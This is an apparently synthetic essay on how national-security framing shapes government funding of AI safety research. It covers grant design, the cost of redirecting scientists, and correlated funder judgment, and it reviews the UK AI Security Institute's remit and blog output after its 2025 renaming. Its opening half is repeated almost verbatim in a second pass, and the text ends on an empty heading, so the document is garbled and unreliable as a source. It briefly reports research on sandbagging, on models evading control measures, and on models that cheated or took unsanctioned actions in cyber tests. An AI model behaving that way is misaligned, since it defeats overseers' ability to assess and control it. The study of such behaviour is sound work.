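# National-security framing in government funding of AI safety research

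## How funders steer research, and when several funders judge as one

National-security framing in AI safety funding means justifying and ranking research by its bearing on threats to the state, such as cyber-attacks, biological weapons and hostile governments. Philanthropic foundations and the companies that build AI systems paid for much of the early research on AI safety. Governments began setting up dedicated institutes in late 2023, and two of the best known changed their names in 2025. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February. The science secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications. In June, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation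 (CAISI) (*Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025).

When a government funds safety research on national-security grounds, its officials might judge for themselves which alignment research matters, and so correct mistakes that foundations and companies make. They might bring a bias of their own that other governments share, or they might repeat the existing funders' priorities with more money. The outcome depends on how much any funder can steer research and on how much different funders' mistakes overlap.

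### The research areas

Alignment is research on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Control is research on keeping an AI system from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned. Interpretability researchers study a model's internals, the numbers inside it rather than the text it produces, to try to work out why it behaves as it does. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep behaving correctly when someone deliberately tries to make it fail, for instance with an input built to slip past its safeguards. Some attackers plant a backdoor (or trojan) in the model beforehand, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present.

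Several of these areas bear on misuse risk, which covers harm done by people who use an AI system as a tool, as distinct from harm the system causes against its operators' intentions. Governments most often mention misuse involving cyber-attacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

A security ministry has an interest in misuse and robustness because both involve a human adversary. Alignment problems can arise without one. Interpretability is relevant to both kinds of problem, since the same method might expose a foreign power's backdoor or a goal that nobody intended the model to have. A researcher can therefore truthfully describe the same project in terms of security or alignment, which makes it hard to tell from a programme's language alone whether the security justification changed the research or only its description.

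### Where a funder can steer

Funders first steer research through the wording of the call. *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (Mancuso and Broström, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of competition. In an open scheme, the funder names a broad objective, and scientists propose their own questions and methods. In a request for applications (RFA), the funder sets aside money for a single competition on a topic it has chosen and specifies the objective and methodology in advance.

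The choice of topic can pass through several hands. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, issues many calls for research on chosen topics. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) used these calls to study how scientists respond to targeted money. NIH staff told Myers, an economist, that some of the pressure behind the calls was political. Members of Congress write requests for research on particular diseases into the annual spending bills, and their staff follow up by telephone. The calls were also meant to fill "portfolio gaps", areas of science where the agency had no active grants. The paper's online appendix gives the example of Zika. After the outbreak of 2016–17, Congress asked for work on the virus, and NIH included a Zika vaccine in a call titled "Countermeasures Against Select Pathogens", which also covered many resistant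 bacteria and emerging viruses. The programme was therefore broader than the political reason for funding it. If a government wins a budget by talking about bioweapons or hostile states, agency staff could broaden its use in a similar way, provided they have room to do so.

Industry, like politicians, influences funders from outside. Mancuso and Broström note that its preferences are an important basis for deciding what to target in many directed schemes. A government call can therefore reflect companies' priorities even if no company has paid for it.

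Eligibility rules shape research before anyone reads a proposal. The European Commission has restricted some calls to consortia to promote cooperation across borders and between universities and firms. A security programme could similarly restrict applications to domestic institutions or to people with a security clearance. Such a rule changes who applies, and therefore which methods and assumptions appear in the proposals, even if the call does not specify either.

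Reviewers then decide what counts as good. The NIH convenes a separate review group for each RFA, while open applications go to standing groups that cover a scientific field. At the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research, whose calls Mancuso and Broström studied, the panel that decides funding also helps design the call, and the foundation rejects some applications before any external reviewer sees them. These arrangements are fairly ordinary, but they closely link the choice of topic to the choice of winner.

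How a funder combines its reviewers' scores also affects which projects it funds. In a choice experiment with a large sample of active biomedical researchers, the economist Richard Carson and his co-authors found that scientists, unlike funding agencies, systematically prefer to fund projects on which reviewers disagree. Applying those preferences to earlier studies that mimicked NIH review changed marginal funding decisions for ten percent of projects. So a funder that ranks proposals by average score steers research towards projects that nobody dislikes, even if it doesn't intend to.

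Programme staff can reshape a proposal before formal review. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, recommends that US agencies use this power more. Applicants would submit short concept notes, programme officers would comment on them and filter out the weaker ones, and only the remaining applicants would write full applications for peer review. The case for this is that it saves time and lets younger scientists try out an idea without preparing a long application. An official could also suggest that a project on deceptive models, for example, would fare better as one on detecting tampering. Outside reviewers would then see only the revised version, and an archive of funded proposals would not record the original idea.

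Once funding begins, a funder's control over the research depends on milestones, the results a researcher must deliver by set dates to keep receiving money. Tight milestones hold researchers to the plan, but they also favour work with foreseeable results. Mancuso and Broström review earlier studies that raise this worry about short projects in general, that they push scientists away from uncertain work and towards results they can demonstrate soon. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) offered hypothetical grants with randomized terms to a nationally representative sample of American academics and found that longer grants made researchers more willing to take risks only if they had tenure. Longer and larger grants both reduced researchers' emphasis on speed.

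Secrecy is the tool most specific to security funders. Classifying research, or requiring papers to be cleared before publication, limits who can check a result and who can build on it. It also limits who learns what the funder wants, which matters because a public call for proposals seems to influence even scientists who never receive a grant from it.

### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

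All of these instruments assume that scientists will change their research topics for funding. Myers's study is the best-known attempt to measure how much money that takes. He combined data on the money offered in each NIH call, the similarity between each scientist's earlier publications and the call's aims, and whether the scientist applied. If a scientist applies to a call far from their earlier work when the sum is large, but ignores an equally distant call when the sum is small, that helps show how much money it takes to get them to change topics. Myers measured similarity with an algorithm that scores two texts as close when they share topics, with more weight on rare ones, and his model accounted for applicants considering how many rivals were likely to apply.

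Myers found that it takes a lot of money to change what scientists work on. According to the abstract of the 2018 working paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. That is a small move, which the appendix illustrates with a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A close next project would be a trial of a dengue vaccine in the same species, and an average one would be a DNA vaccine against an immunodeficiency virus, again in rhesus monkeys. The fourfold increase is what it takes to move the virologist from the close project to the average one. Myers (2019) restated the finding in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, a summary for a general audience. Scientists would expect roughly $4 million to change their research by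 30 percent, a shift he commonly saw in the data. The calls set aside about $2–3 million each, and no common NIH grant pays one scientist that much.

Researchers' decisions to apply depended far more on how similar their work was to the funding call than on the money offered. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th. A targeted call therefore mostly attracts people already working on related topics.

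Myers compared applicants whose proposals were of equal quality but whose chances differed because of unrelated budget limits at the NIH. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call, but both effects faded after four to five years. Still, he suggests in the published abstract that more productive scientists pursue these targeted grants, which may more than offset the extra cost.

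The Swedish evidence complicates this picture. Mancuso and Broström matched applicants to 21 calls between 2011 and 2018 with similar scientists who could have applied but did not. They then measured how closely each person's publications resembled the text of the call, before and after it. Over the five years after a call, applicants moved towards its topic by 12.3 percent of a standard deviation more than non-applicants, and rejected applicants by 11.6 percent more. Winners and rejected applicants did not differ significantly, and younger male winners even tended to drift away from the topic. Winners also did not publish significantly more papers than rejected applicants, so extra papers on other topics cannot have hidden the effect of the grant.

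Mancuso and Broström's interpretation is that the call for proposals itself changes what people research. Writing a proposal gives applicants ideas and collaborators, and they carry on with both whether or not they win, so the grant works rather like a prize. I am a bit cautious about this interpretation because a shift of 12 percent of a standard deviation is small, and because applicants may have been turning towards the topic already, before their published papers showed it. The two studies' findings about winners also differ, at least for the first few years. Mancuso and Broström suggest that the difference may come from Myers's setting in biomedicine and from his measure of similarity, which uses medical subject headings.

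## How funders steer research, and when several funders judge as one

National-security framing in the funding of AI safety research means justifying and ranking research by its relevance to threats to the state, such as cyber-attack, biological weapons and hostile governments. Philanthropic foundations and the companies that build AI systems paid for much of the early research on AI safety. Governments set up dedicated institutes from late 2023, and two of the best known changed their names in 2025. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February. The science secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications. In June, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards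 and Innovation (CAISI) (*Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025).

When a government funds safety research on national-security grounds, its officials might judge for themselves which alignment research matters, and so correct mistakes that foundations and companies make. They might instead bring a bias of their own that other governments share, or repeat the existing funders' priorities with more money behind them. The effect depends on how much any funder can steer research and how often different funders make the same mistakes.

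### The research areas

Alignment is research on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Control is research on keeping an AI system from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internals, meaning the numbers inside it rather than the text it produces. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep behaving correctly when someone deliberately tries to make it fail, for instance with an input designed to bypass its safeguards. Some attackers plant a backdoor (or trojan) in a model before it is used, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only with a particular trigger.

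Several of these areas relate to misuse risk, the risk that people will use an AI system as a tool to cause harm. Harm that a system causes against its operators' intentions is a separate category. The standard examples of misuse involve cyber-attacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

A security ministry has an obvious interest in misuse and robustness, since both involve a human adversary, while alignment need not. Interpretability can serve either interest, because the same method might expose a backdoor planted by a foreign power or an unintended goal. A researcher can therefore truthfully describe the same project as security or alignment work, which makes it hard to tell from a programme's language alone whether the security justification changed the research or only how it was described.

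### Where a funder can steer

Funders first steer research through the wording of the call. In *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, Mancuso and Broström (2023) distinguish two kinds of competition. In an open scheme, the funder names a broad objective, and scientists propose their own questions and methods. In a request for applications (RFA), the funder sets money aside for a single competition on a topic it has chosen, and fixes the objective and methodology in advance.

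Several people can shape the topic of a funding call. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest single funder of biomedical research, runs many calls on chosen topics, and the economist Kyle Myers (2020) used them in *The Elasticity of Science* to study how scientists respond to targeted money. NIH staff gave him two main reasons for the calls. The first was political pressure: members of Congress write requests for research on particular topics into the annual spending bills, and often follow up with phone calls and visits. The second was "portfolio gaps", areas of science where the agency had no active grants. Myers gives the example of Zika in the online appendix. After the 2016–17 outbreak, Congress asked for work on the virus, and NIH included a Zika vaccine in a call titled "Countermeasures Against Select Pathogens", which also covered many resistant bacteria and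 emerging viruses. The resulting programme was broader than the political reason for funding it. Staff could similarly broaden a budget that a government wins by talking about bioweapons or hostile states, if they have room to do so.

Industry, as well as politicians, can influence what funders target. Mancuso and Broström note that in many directed schemes, industry's preferences are an important basis for that decision. A government call can therefore reflect company priorities even if no company paid for it.

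Funders can steer research through eligibility rules before anyone reads a proposal. To promote cooperation across borders and between universities and firms, the European Commission has limited some calls to consortia. A security programme could similarly admit only domestic institutions, or only people with a clearance. Such a rule changes who applies, and therefore which methods and assumptions the funder can choose from.

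Reviewers then decide what counts as good. The NIH convenes a separate review group for each request for applications (RFA). At the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research, whose calls Mancuso and Broström studied, the panel that makes the funding decisions also helps design the call, and the foundation rejects some applications before any external reviewer sees them. These arrangements are fairly ordinary, but they closely link choosing the topic with choosing the winners.

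How a funder combines its reviewers' scores also affects which research it supports. In a choice experiment with a large sample of active biomedical researchers, the economist Richard Carson and his co-authors found that scientists, unlike funding agencies, systematically prefer to fund projects on which reviewers disagree. They estimated that adopting expert scientists' preferences would change marginal funding decisions for ten percent of projects under a process like the NIH's. So a funder that ranks proposals by average score alone, intentionally or not, steers away from divisive projects.

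Programme staff can reshape a proposal before formal review. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, suggests that US agencies make more use of this stage. Applicants would send in short concept notes, programme officers would comment on them and filter out the weaker ones, and only the remaining applicants would write full applications for peer review. This is meant to save time and let younger scientists try out an idea without preparing a long application. It would also let an official tell an applicant that a project on deceptive models, for example, would fare better as one on detecting tampering. The outside reviewers would then see only the revised version.

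After a funder awards a grant, its control over the research depends on milestones, the results a researcher must deliver by set dates to keep receiving money. Tight milestones keep researchers to the plan, but they also favour work with predictable results. Mancuso and Broström review earlier studies that raise a similar worry about short projects in general, that they push scientists away from uncertain work and towards results they can demonstrate soon. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) offered hypothetical grants with randomized terms to a nationally representative sample of academic researchers. Longer grants made researchers more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Longer and larger grants both reduced researchers' emphasis on speed.

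Secrecy is the tool most distinctive of security funders. Classification rules and requirements to clear papers before publication limit who can check a result or build on it. They also limit who learns what the funder wants. This may matter more than one would expect, because a public call for proposals seems to influence scientists who never receive a grant from it.

### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

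All of these instruments depend on scientists going where the money is. Myers tried to estimate how much money it takes to make them change research direction. He used the amount on offer in each NIH call, the similarity between each scientist's earlier publications and the call's aims, and whether the scientist applied. If a scientist applies to a call far from their earlier work for a large sum, but ignores an equally distant one for a small sum, those choices give some indication of the amount needed. Myers measured similarity with an algorithm that scores two texts as close when they share topics, giving rare topics more weight. His model also accounted for the number of rivals each applicant could expect.

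Myers found that redirecting scientists is expensive. According to the abstract of his 2018 working paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The appendix illustrates how small that move is with a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A close next project would be a trial of a dengue vaccine, and an average one would be a DNA vaccine against an immunodeficiency virus, both in the same species. The fourfold increase pays for the step from the close project to the average one. In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, a summary for a general audience, Myers (2019) estimated that scientists would expect roughly $4 million to change their research by 30 percent, a shift he commonly saw in the data. The calls themselves set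 aside about $2–3 million each.

Researchers' decisions to apply depended far more on how similar their work was to the call than on money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th. A targeted call therefore mostly attracts researchers already working on related topics.

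Myers compared applicants with equally good proposals whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated budget limits at the NIH. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call, but both effects faded after four to five years. However, more productive scientists seem to pursue these grants, and the published abstract suggests that this may more than offset the extra cost of targeted funding.

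In Sweden, however, Mancuso and Broström found no significant difference between winning and rejected applicants in how far their publications moved towards the topic of a funding call. They matched applicants to 21 calls between 2011 and 2018 with similar scientists who could have applied but did not, and measured how close each person's publications were to the text of the call before and after it. Over the five years after a call, applicants moved towards it by 12.3 percent of a standard deviation more than non-applicants, and rejected applicants alone moved by 11.6 percent more. Younger male winners even tended to drift away from the topic. Winners did not publish significantly more papers than losers, so papers from side projects are unlikely to have hidden an effect of the grant.

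Mancuso and Broström think the call itself changes research, because writing a proposal gives people ideas and collaborators that they carry on with whether or not they win. The grant therefore works rather like a prize. This interpretation needs some caution because the shift is small, at twelve percent of a standard deviation, and applicants may already have been turning towards the topic in unpublished work. The two studies also disagree about winners, at least for the first few years. Mancuso and Broström suggest that the difference may come from Myers's biomedical setting or from his use of medical subject headings to measure similarity.

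It is unclear how far these prices apply to AI. In Myers's setting, changing direction is hard partly because of equipment, with single instruments that routinely cost more than $100,000, and partly because of training, taste and habit. An AI researcher who moves from interpretability to robustness keeps the same computers and much of the same code, so equipment should be a smaller obstacle, but training may not be. The research itself may also have less impact after a move. In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an outside reviewer says the study has strong data for a "pivot penalty", a decline in the impact of research as scientists venture further from their past focus, but thinks it neglects the benefits of pivoting and some other explanations, such as the timing of rewards.

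The easiest way for a government to get security-relevant alignment research is to fund people whose work already fits that description or can be presented that way. A list of funded topics is therefore weak evidence of the government's influence on research. It is better to compare what grantees worked on before and after they received the money, and ideally to do the same for rejected applicants over the same period.

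### Correlated judgment

Even when funders steer research as well as they can, whether the field benefits from having more of them depends on how correlated their judgment is, meaning how often they are right or wrong about the same things.

The oldest version of the problem concerns juries. Condorcet showed in 1785 that if each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and the jurors err independently, the majority becomes more reliable as the jury grows. Five jurors who are each right 60 percent of the time reach the right verdict by majority about 68 percent of the time. If the five always vote alike, they are right only 60 percent of the time. Krishna Ladha showed in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes* (1992) that the majority still does better than the average juror as long as the average correlation between votes stays below a certain bound.

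Funders give estimates rather than verdicts, and for estimates there is a convenient formula. Let each of n funders estimate the worth of a research direction, and let each estimate miss the truth by an error with variance σ². If the errors are independent, the average of the estimates has an error variance of σ²/n. If the errors correlate at r for the average pair, the variance of the average is larger:

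(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

Independent funders would match that variance if there were only this many of them:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The effective number of funders falls from n, the actual number, when the correlation r is zero to 1 when r is one. For any r above zero, it cannot exceed 1/r. At a correlation of 0.6, then, any number of funders would count as fewer than 1.7 independent ones.

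*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) developed the idea that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and found that the value of each further source can fall very rapidly. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have* (1991), a follow-up in the same journal, addresses the question most relevant here, which is how much one more expert adds when that expert's errors correlate with those of the experts already consulted.

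Correlation describes errors that vary from one judgment to the next and happen to vary together. A shared bias is an error in the same direction by every funder in the group. If all of them overrate a research direction by an amount b, averaging leaves b exactly where it was, and it adds b² to the mean squared error:

mean squared error = b² + σ² / effective number

More funders shrink only the second term.

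The following example illustrates this with invented correlations that describe no real funder. It starts with four philanthropic funders whose errors correlate at 0.6, then adds governments.

| Funders (invented) | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Four philanthropists, 0.6 with each other | 0.60 | 1.43 |
| The same, plus one government at 0.1 with each | 0.40 | 1.92 |
| The same, plus one government at 0.6 with each | 0.60 | 1.47 |
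| The same, plus four governments at 0.8 with each other and 0.1 with the philanthropists | 0.36 | 2.29 |
| The same, plus four governments at 0.8 with each other and 0.6 with the philanthropists | 0.64 | 1.45 |

One government adds about half an independent funder if its errors are mostly separate from the philanthropists', but almost nothing if it shares them. Four governments that think very much alike count as only 1.18 funders by themselves, but they raise the total to 2.29 if their errors have little to do with the philanthropists'. If they share those errors, the total is slightly lower than it would be with one government, because half the weight in the average goes to a group whose members mostly repeat one another.

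So a second group of funders can share a bias and still add diversity, provided its errors differ from the first group's. The same is true of the bias term. If four foundations all overrate some direction by 0.5, in units where a typical funder's random error is 1, their shared bias adds 0.25 to the mean squared error. Adding four governments that also overrate it by 0.5 leaves the 0.25 unchanged. If the governments all underrate it by 0.3 instead, the average is off by only 0.1 and the added error drops to 0.01, even though every funder is biased.

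The formula assumes that all funders have equal weight and are equally accurate, which may not be true of real funders. With the single government at 0.1, the best weights would give that government 40 percent of the total rather than 20, raising the effective number from 1.92 to 2.17. Accuracy matters too. Adding a government whose errors are uncorrelated with the philanthropists' but three times as large would, in a simple average, lower the effective number from 1.43 to 1.24.

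A deeper objection is that funders do not average their views. Each spends its own money, and an unpopular line of research needs only one backer to survive. Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a scientific community can do better if some of its members work on approaches that look less promising than the leading one, because the hundredth person working on the leading approach adds little. On that view, a dissenting funder may be worth having even if its estimates are somewhat worse than everyone else's, and the effective number understates its value.

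### Four signs of a shared judgment

Nobody can calculate r for real funders, because nobody knows the true worth of the research directions they are judging. But an outsider can look for signs that the funders' errors are likely to coincide.

Of the kinds of overlap between funders, shared topics are the easiest to check but the weakest evidence that the funders judge as one. Two funders may back the same work because both are right, and the formula concerns their errors rather than their agreement. The comparison has to look at individual projects because programme labels can mislead. Two programmes on "robustness" can have nothing in common, while a security programme and a charitable one can pay the same laboratory for the same experiments under different headings.

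If two funders consult the same twenty reviewers and advisers, whatever those people get wrong reaches both. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and it may feel reassuring to those involved. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) describes how scientists who come to share problems, data, methods and collaborators trust one another's findings more as they become less independent, so their certainty rises while the likelihood of replication falls. The argument is about researchers, but it seems to apply at least as well to a funder's panel drawn from one circle of them. Staff who move from a foundation to a ministry can also carry errors from one funder to another, though they may change their minds in the new job.

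If a government's list of dangers is based on one that a company or foundation published earlier, it is poor evidence that the earlier list was right. Dates and acknowledgements can often settle who borrowed from whom. But a common origin doesn't prove that the lists are wrong. In work on the NIH that Myers cites, Hegde and Sampat found that lobbying by disease advocates was a key driver of what Congress asked for. They also found that this lobbying tracked both the burden of disease and the scientific opportunities, which means the outside pressure carried real information.

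Topics missing from every funder's portfolio are the hardest sign of shared judgment to see, and probably the most telling. NIH staff look for gaps in their own portfolio, but a funder that does only this will never notice a topic missing from everyone's. Finding one requires comparing several portfolios, then checking whether anyone considered the topic and rejected it for a reason, since some topics deserve neglect. But a gap can also arise without anyone disliking the topic, if all the funders rank proposals by average score and so reject the same projects that divide reviewers, or if they all need to name an adversary to justify the money.

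## The UK institute after its renaming in February 2025

Peter Kyle announced the new name on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy. In its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would start a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, to work on crimes including the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. It would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which belongs to the Ministry of Defence; the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security; and the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR).

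Kyle said in the same release that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. In a written statement to Parliament ten days later, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected "the priorities that they have always focused on". If that is right, we can't learn much from the renaming about how national-security framing affects research, because the institute already worked that way under its old name. Otherwise, its remit and output should differ before and after the renaming.

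Kyle's speech gives some reason to believe him, at least about alignment. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said that the institute's scientists were studying chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and how AI "could undermine human control", and that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. So he counted alignment problems as security problems from the first day.

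In his letter to the committee chair, Kyle supported this by citing the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which was led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and warned that risks might come from the models themselves. The institute had coordinated the report's interim edition in 2024, so the report was not a fully independent source.

### Objections to the change

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies how AI affects society, objected to what the government had cut. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, argued that the government had promised to tackle a range of harms through the AI Safety Institute, and that it was now unclear whether anyone would. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that inaction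 could turn the public against AI. In further remarks quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, he accepted that national security is an essential duty of government but said somebody still had to study AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment.

Kyle replied, in the letter and the written statement, that his department dealt with bias elsewhere. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance. He explained who was responsible for bias but answered only part of the objection, because the institute tests leading models before their release, with the developers' cooperation, and a competition for solutions to bias doesn't provide that kind of access.

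AI Now is a research institute critical of the large AI companies. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), welcomed signs that the UK institute might investigate the risks of using AI in defence, because the leading models have security weaknesses and an adversary could extract sensitive data from them. But she worried that officials would apply superficial scrutiny "under the banner of security" and approve systems that were not ready. She wanted independent evaluation, insulated from partnerships with industry.

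The government took nearly the opposite view. Kyle told Parliament that the institute's work was rooted in its partnerships with the leading companies, which made its tests possible. The Munich press release also announced an agreement with Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, on using AI in public services. I think both sides have a point. An evaluator would see much less without the companies' cooperation, but depending on that cooperation gives it a reason to keep them happy. A fair test is whether the institute publishes awkward findings about its partners' models, and it did so several times in 2026.

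Other observers disagreed about the direction of the change. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours faster adoption of AI, complained in ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025) that the government was "doubling down" on an already narrow focus on risk. The OECD policy database's entry *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes the new mandate as broader, covering both safety and security. The Center's complaint supports Kyle, since it comes from a critic who also thought the focus predated the renaming.

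### What the remit covered before and after

When Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up the institute in 2023, he wanted it to explore risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme ones. According to The Independent, its remit just before the renaming covered crime and security, AI's wider effects on society, the risk of AI becoming autonomous, and the effectiveness of safety measures. The institute's public account of its tests in May 2024 was more technical and closer to its focus after the renaming. By then it had tested models' cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, their ability to act as agents, and the strength of their safeguards.

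The fullest statement after the renaming is the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025. The institute gives three considerations for choosing research areas:

- whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security
- whether the most advanced AI makes that risk particularly worse
- whether a government-backed research organisation is best placed to deliver the solution

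The first of these would let in a serious social harm with no security angle. A few paragraphs later, though, the institute describes its chosen domains as risks that could cause severe and widespread harm *and* threaten national security. This may just be loose drafting, but the two versions would exclude very different things. The domains themselves fit the looser version better:

| Risk domain | What the institute studies |
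|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | AI that helps people carry out cyber-attacks |
| Dual-use science | AI whose scientific skill could also help people do harm |
| Criminal misuse | AI that helps with other crimes |
| Autonomous systems | AI that escapes control or does harm without meaningful human oversight |
| Societal resilience | Large-scale effects of widespread use, including on jobs and markets |
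| Human influence | AI that manipulates, persuades or deceives people |

The work on autonomous systems is alignment and control research by any ordinary standard. The team tests whether models can get around the measures meant to control them, and whether they are inclined to. It is particularly worried about sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test, hiding what it can do. One remedy it planned to study is a form of interpretability that uses simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity to pick up deception. The team also borrows methods from the nuclear and aviation industries to map how control might fail. None of this work requires a human adversary, though the institute's one-line definition of the domain still begins with "the misuse of AI systems".

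Societal resilience is further from anything a security ministry would normally fund. The institute calls it a new activity for 2025 and lists overreliance on AI, labour-market changes that threaten economic stability, and instability caused by many AI agents interacting. The institute thus at least partly addressed Birtwistle's worry about jobs three months later. The human influence team studies emotional bonds with chatbots as well as political and commercial manipulation. The institute gives a security reason for some of this work, since persuasive AI could help attackers trick people during a cyber-attack, but the planned studies go well beyond that. Bias, which Sunak had named, is not among the six domains.

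The agenda also has deliberate gaps: the institute gives no details of its work on dual-use science and says that the sensitivity of its work prevents it from publishing "the full scope of our methods and research objectives". Kyle had said in Munich that the government would share with allies its test results on models from around the world but could not discuss them publicly. Outsiders would not see it if the security framing changed the research most in these areas. Under each list of future objectives, the institute adds that government priorities may inform what it takes on next, so ministers can steer the programme without renaming the institute again.

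### What the institute published

The institute's blog gives a rough check on what it worked on. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists 97 posts between February 2024 and 26 October 2026, 25 from before the renaming and 72 from after it. The institute gave 27 posts no subject label and labelled another 35 only "Organisation", so each post is counted below under one subject, judging by its title and summary.

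| Subject | Before (25 posts) | After (72 posts) |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber capabilities and defence | 1 | 9 |
| Chemistry and biology | 0 | 2 |
| Crime | 0 | 3 |
| Safeguards against misuse and tampering | 1 | 6 |
| Alignment, control and oversight | 1 | 17 |
| Human influence and society | 1 | 7 |
| Evaluation methods and tools | 7 | 12 |
| Organisation news and posts on several risks | 14 | 16 |

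Only four posts in the early column concern a single risk or remedy, too few to compare shares with the later column. In its first year the institute mostly wrote about itself, its partnerships and its methods. The later column shows that security did not displace all other subjects. Of its 44 posts with a specific subject, 20 concern misuse in some form, 17 concern alignment, control and oversight, and seven concern people and society.

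The timing of the cyber posts also suggests that the renaming alone doesn't explain them. All nine appeared between February and July 2026, at least a year after the renaming was announced in Munich. Several report tests of new models, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, that were much better at cyber tasks than earlier ones. The institute probably wrote more about cyber-attacks because models had become better at them.

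These counts cover only the work the institute chose to advertise in blog posts, so they omit secret work and papers that got no post. They also give a short note the same weight as a year's research. Some of the sorting is debatable. Four of the posts under alignment concern models that cheated or took unsanctioned action in cyber tests or simulated attacks, and moving them to the cyber row would leave alignment and cyber with 13 posts each.

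The institute continued to study how AI influences people. In September 2025 it published "Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?", a large study of how people use chatbots for political information. That subject is close to the misinformation that Sunak had put on the original list. In December the institute reported on large-scale experiments on AI persuasion, published the same day in *Science*. In April 2026 its researchers found that the phrasing of a user's input affects a model's sycophancy, its tendency to tell people what they want to hear. A benchmark in June tested in five languages whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked.

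Bias is different, but the blog gives little sign that the institute dropped an active programme. None of the 25 earlier posts mentions bias in its title or summary, although some of the broader ones may have touched on it. The government seems to have withdrawn a promise more than it stopped existing research. That still matters to anyone who was counting on the promise, and it means the institute with the best access to new models will probably not study bias.

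### Budget, staff and a new department

According to its progress reports, the institute took on 23 new researchers between October 2023 and February 2024, and its technical team had passed 30 by May 2024. It had recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford, and in the 2025 agenda it says it hired technical experts from top industry and academic laboratories. Hiring from these places is probably the only way to build such a team quickly, but it also means that many of the people who give the government its independent view of AI risk learned the subject in the same places as the people advising companies and foundations.

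By the time of the agenda, the institute was calling itself the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security, though it gave no headcount to support the claim. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the institute's US counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the UK institute's budget, which implies a UK budget of about $80 million. This is a news agency's estimate rather than an official account, and a single figure from late 2026 can't show whether the renaming brought in more money.

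The institute's place in government changed more clearly than its budget. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the science department that had housed it. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister (*Machinery of Government changes*, Cabinet Office, 2026). Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* The move brings the institute closer to the prime minister but risks a conflict of interest, because the Cabinet Office took charge of spreading AI through the civil service at the same time. Khlaaf's point about independence from industry could apply to a department that wants to buy the industry's products.

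### Two small grant schemes

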